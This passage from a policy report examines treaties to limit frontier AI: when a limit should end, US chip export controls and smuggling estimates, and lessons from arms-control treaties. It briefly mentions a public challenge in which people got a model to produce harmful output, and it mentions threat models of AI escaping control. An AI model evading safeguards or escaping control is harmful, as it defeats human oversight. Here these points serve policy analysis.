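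An agreement could remedy some of MAIM's faults. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them, which outsiders can observe more easily than research progress. The draft treaty does this, and its inspectors could visit a suspicious site and perhaps establish that it was harmless before anyone attacked it. If they found a violation in a nuclear-armed country, its rivals would still have to decide whether stopping the violation was worth the risk of war.

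### How a limit would end

A government may be more willing to join an agreement, and less tempted to cheat, if it can see how the agreement will end. Finke examined major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. An agreement to limit AI also needs to specify when the limit would end, because most supporters want to lift it once people know how to develop more powerful systems safely.

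The simplest solution is a fixed date, after which members vote on whether to continue. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safer. A fixed date also makes cheating more tempting as it approaches. Suppose a state would gain 5 from a secret project if it went undetected, but lose 2 for every remaining year of mutual restraint if it were caught. With five years left, it would lose 10, so a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter it. With one year left, it would lose only 2, so the chance would have to be 71%.

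Governments could instead lift the limit when AI meets a safety condition, but they would have to agree on the condition. An expert council might be satisfied that people could control AI while some governments still worried about unemployment or terrorism. Finke considers several narrower conditions but thinks none is sufficient alone. One is that a system withstands attempts to make it produce harmful output. In an experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on such attempts and none succeeded on all ten test cases, but after the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Another condition is a period without serious AI incidents, but opponents of lifting the limit could stage an incident, and the good behaviour of permitted models would be little evidence of how more powerful ones would behave.

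Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A single great power could therefore probably end the limit by refusing an extension, whereas under the open-ended draft treaty it could keep the limit in force by refusing to change it.

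The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. His main concern is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves, so they require a year's notice and the removal or destruction of its large chip clusters. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate with that, and under the draft it would remain exposed to Protective Actions.

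If a limit ends suddenly, AI capabilities could jump further than they ever have. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to lapse will prepare for that day. Suppose that over five years they acquire ten times as many chips, and training methods keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, which compounds to 243-fold. When the limit ended, they could start training runs with 2,430 times the effective computing power of those possible when it began. The jump would be smaller if members obeyed the draft treaty's ban on research and any caps on chip production imposed under it. Finke would also raise the limit gradually. If governments raised it tenfold at a time, an increase of 2,430 times would take four steps, and testers could examine the new models after each one.

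## What chip export controls and arms treaties show about enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the largest cross-border restriction on AI that any government has enforced, so they are the best evidence of what happens to a limit when people can make billions of dollars by evading it. Because China never agreed to the controls, arms treaties are better evidence of what rival governments will accept from each other, though they cover weapons that differ from AI in important ways.

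### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export controls on chips. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels and apply to anyone who exports one from the United States, re-exports it from another country or transfers it to someone else abroad. American law applies to foreign sellers because the chips, though mostly made in Taiwan, use American designs and technology.

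A seller who wants to supply a restricted customer has to apply for a licence. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it almost always refuses them, and reviews others case by case.

US officials have changed the rules repeatedly. They tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 they began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. They lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for paying the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

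In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. An exporter must show that its sales will not delay American customers' orders and that the Chinese buyer will screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. The rule sets a generous cap on sales of each chip to China, at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, each about as fast as an H100.

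The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' branches in most other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sales to such branches needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that US officials disagreed about whether this closed a real gap. If it did, Chinese firms might have been able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for 18 months. Lawyers cited by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, considered the May statement a clarification. If officials in one government can't agree on what their own rule used to forbid, two rival governments will need to draft any agreement very carefully.

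Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, because US rules generally let them rent computing power abroad. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A rule issued two weeks earlier requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

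The new rule took effect within days of its release. A treaty could not change that fast, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to agree to any amendment. But the United States can also loosen its controls just as quickly, as it did in January.

### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It concludes that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

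Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it started with public allegations of smuggling, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

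The first method's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced Epoch AI's assumed range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. With no other adjustment, 300,000 known smuggled chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% were discovered and 3 million if 10% were.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both later estimates drew on the CNAS model, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Customs data offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China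 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent at least half of them to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's data centres accounted for only about 86,000 of them, and nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

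US authorities said in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (summarised in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The Commerce Department had been conducting its own inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that this inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors. Both accounts could be true. As of 11 November, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported.

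Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Although he has an interest in spreading the responsibility, he is probably right on that last point, because a manufacturer can refuse a suspicious order but can't search a warehouse in a foreign country.

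These leaks would matter more under a treaty than under the present controls. The controls can succeed if China has fewer chips than it would otherwise, but a treaty that caps training has to stop individual projects. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could be completed in a year with 7,900 H100s. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling is 37 times that number, though the smuggled chips are scattered among many owners.

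### Proposals to check where chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him that the company could of course meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The company put nothing in writing, so the claim rests on his recollection.

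A weak version of the Chip Security Act would catch few smugglers. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described amateur, points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips back beforehand. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year to impose one.

Even perfect location checks would not have revealed the rented chips in Malaysia, because the chips were where their owners said they were. To find out who is using a chip, somebody has to check the data centre's customers, as the November rule now effectively requires. Checks on new exports also do not find chips that smugglers have already delivered.

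### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. It expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

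China's six leading AI firms would probably buy fewer chips even without export controls, because they earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from the hardware figures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites an estimate that the United States leads by around seven months. Better training methods explain part of this. At the historical rate of improvement, a developer seven months behind needs only about half as many operations as the leader used. A company can also put most of its chips into one training run if it runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. The controls have therefore probably limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models. Nobody knows how large the American lead would be without the controls.

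Export controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic suppliers will have 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026. A domestic share also rises when imports fall, so opponents of the controls can't rely on this figure alone to show failure. China's progress in chipmaking depends partly on foreign machines. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important ones, have not fully matched American restrictions on them.

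Chinese self-sufficiency in chips is a problem for treaty supporters for a different reason. The chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart favour depends on a narrow supply chain. A second supply chain in China, which has learned to work around foreign inspectors, would make tracking much harder.

### What China's consent would change

The Chinese government has no duty to help enforce the controls and publicly opposes them. In June, its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise openly.

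Under a treaty, China would have to admit inspectors and punish companies that hid chips. Chinese officials could use records that American investigators can't see. The smuggling figures therefore don't predict how much cheating would occur under a treaty. A treaty would also bind American companies, which can train any model they like under the present controls.

But an agreement would have to begin with a list of chips, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China left 1% of that difference off the list, those 13,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. Even if China meant to declare every chip, it might not know where all the smuggled ones were.

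### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that a ban without inspectors can fail badly. It forbids members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and more than 180 states have joined. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government could send anyone to check. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but did not learn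 the programme's real size until Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

Although the Soviet programme was large, most of its secrets stayed hidden for about 15 years because its staff lived in a state that could punish them and their families. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to reveal a secret AI project.

People who expect China to cheat on an AI agreement can cite this history. It is a strong argument against a simple pledge not to build superintelligence, but a weaker one against a treaty with inspectors. Training a frontier model also still takes thousands of chips, whereas a small laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would miss violators and expose biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies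 could raise the same two objections.

### Nuclear inspections and North Korea

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without weapons are not diverting nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also gave allies less need for their own weapons, but inspectors did confirm that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs.

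Inspections have failed both because inspectors missed violations and because governments failed to end violations that inspectors had found. In Iraq, inspectors visited only the sites the government had declared, and a secret nuclear programme went undiscovered until after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. In North Korea, inspectors had found by 1992, from samples, that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. After years of negotiation, including a deal that froze the programme for a time, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has kept its weapons, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

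Supporters of an AI treaty rely on this precedent more than any other because it shows countries letting foreigners into sensitive buildings. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that those countries agreed to this because they strongly believed in the danger. It assumes that governments negotiating over AI would believe in its danger about as strongly, which the Trump administration currently does not.

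Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison between chips and enriched uranium, and it does have limits. Fuel for most power reactors needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas chips that run AI services for customers can be switched to training a forbidden model within a day. Inspectors would also have much less time, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in weeks. In North Korea, fourteen years passed between the discovery and the first nuclear test, and that still wasn't enough time to prevent the test.

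### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has inspectors to enforce the ban. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors watched their destruction until the United States eliminated the last of them in 2023. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. This is a useful precedent for people who want outside evaluators in AI companies, because a profitable industry has tolerated inspectors for almost 30 years without losing its trade secrets on a large scale.

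Inspectors can only watch the destruction of stocks they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried most of them away within a year. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that government forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The destruction still did some good, because it left Syria's government with far less to use.

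An AI treaty could borrow the chemical weapons method for chips, which inspectors can count and destroy. The method would not work for models, because an inspector who watches a company delete a file learns nothing about copies elsewhere. The countries that gave up chemical weapons also had fairly little use for them by the 1990s, while better AI is the product that frontier companies most want to sell.

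### Counting a rival's missiles

The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors could then mostly count missiles instead of looking inside every one, which would have revealed secrets. New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each year, the two sides exchanged detailed data twice and could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

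Missile treaties are the best evidence that rivals can verify how many missiles each side has without trusting each other or revealing everything. Both camps that want limits on AI cite these treaties, Amodei to support pacing and Scher and colleagues to support a halt.

New START's inspection system broke down for reasons that had little to do with its methods. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The following February it suspended its participation in the treaty, while promising to respect the caps. The treaty expired in February 2026. The United States had found no large violation, but it could no longer check for one. A dispute over Taiwan could end inspections of data centres in the same way. China has also never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces.

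Missiles are also easier to regulate than chips because they sit idle, so the other side can learn most of what it needs to know by counting them. Counting a country's chips doesn't reveal what they are computing.

### How closely AI resembles these weapons

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Long-range missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Few | Most, but not all | Some | Silos and bases | Large data centres, but not small clusters |
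| Scarce inputs | Few | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Few | Specialised parts and warheads | Advanced chips |
| Commercial value | High for related research | High for nuclear power | High for ordinary chemicals | Some, for space rockets | Very high for the restricted product itself |
| Speed of change | Moderate, now faster | Slow | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Ease of copying | Easy with a sample | Hard | Moderate | Hard | Trivial once somebody has the weights |
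| How decisive secret cheating would be | Probably not decisive | A few bombs can deter an attack | Rarely decisive | Only if very large | Disputed |

AI is most like nuclear weapons before a model exists, because training needs scarce equipment in large buildings. Once the model exists, AI is most like biological weapons, because anyone who obtains the weights can easily copy them, just as someone with a microbe can grow more of it. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on training and chips. The biological comparison shows how a dangerous model could spread once somebody publishes or steals it.

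Each of the four treaties bans or caps weapons but leaves the related industry alone. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the industry's main product, so companies would have a reason to press for exemptions as long as it lasted. The US decision to license H200 sales shows that revenue can sway even a government that calls AI a matter of national security.

Numerical limits in an AI treaty would also be hard to maintain because the technology changes so quickly. New START lasted 15 years, and a warhead was as destructive at the end as at the beginning. At the historical rate, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of about 14 million over the same period. Nobody expects the rate to hold for that long, but a limit fixed at the start would be out of date well before the end.

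The most important difference between arms treaties and AI limits may be how much a successful cheat would gain. New START could tolerate small errors because each side had 1,550 deployed warheads, and 50 hidden ones would hardly have altered the balance. If superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, one hidden project could matter more than everything inspectors had counted correctly. Mazarr, who expects the advantages to arrive gradually, can reasonably hope that something like New START would be good enough for AI. Scher and colleagues, who expect a superintelligence to be uncontrollable, need an inspection system that misses almost nothing, and none of these treaties has produced one.
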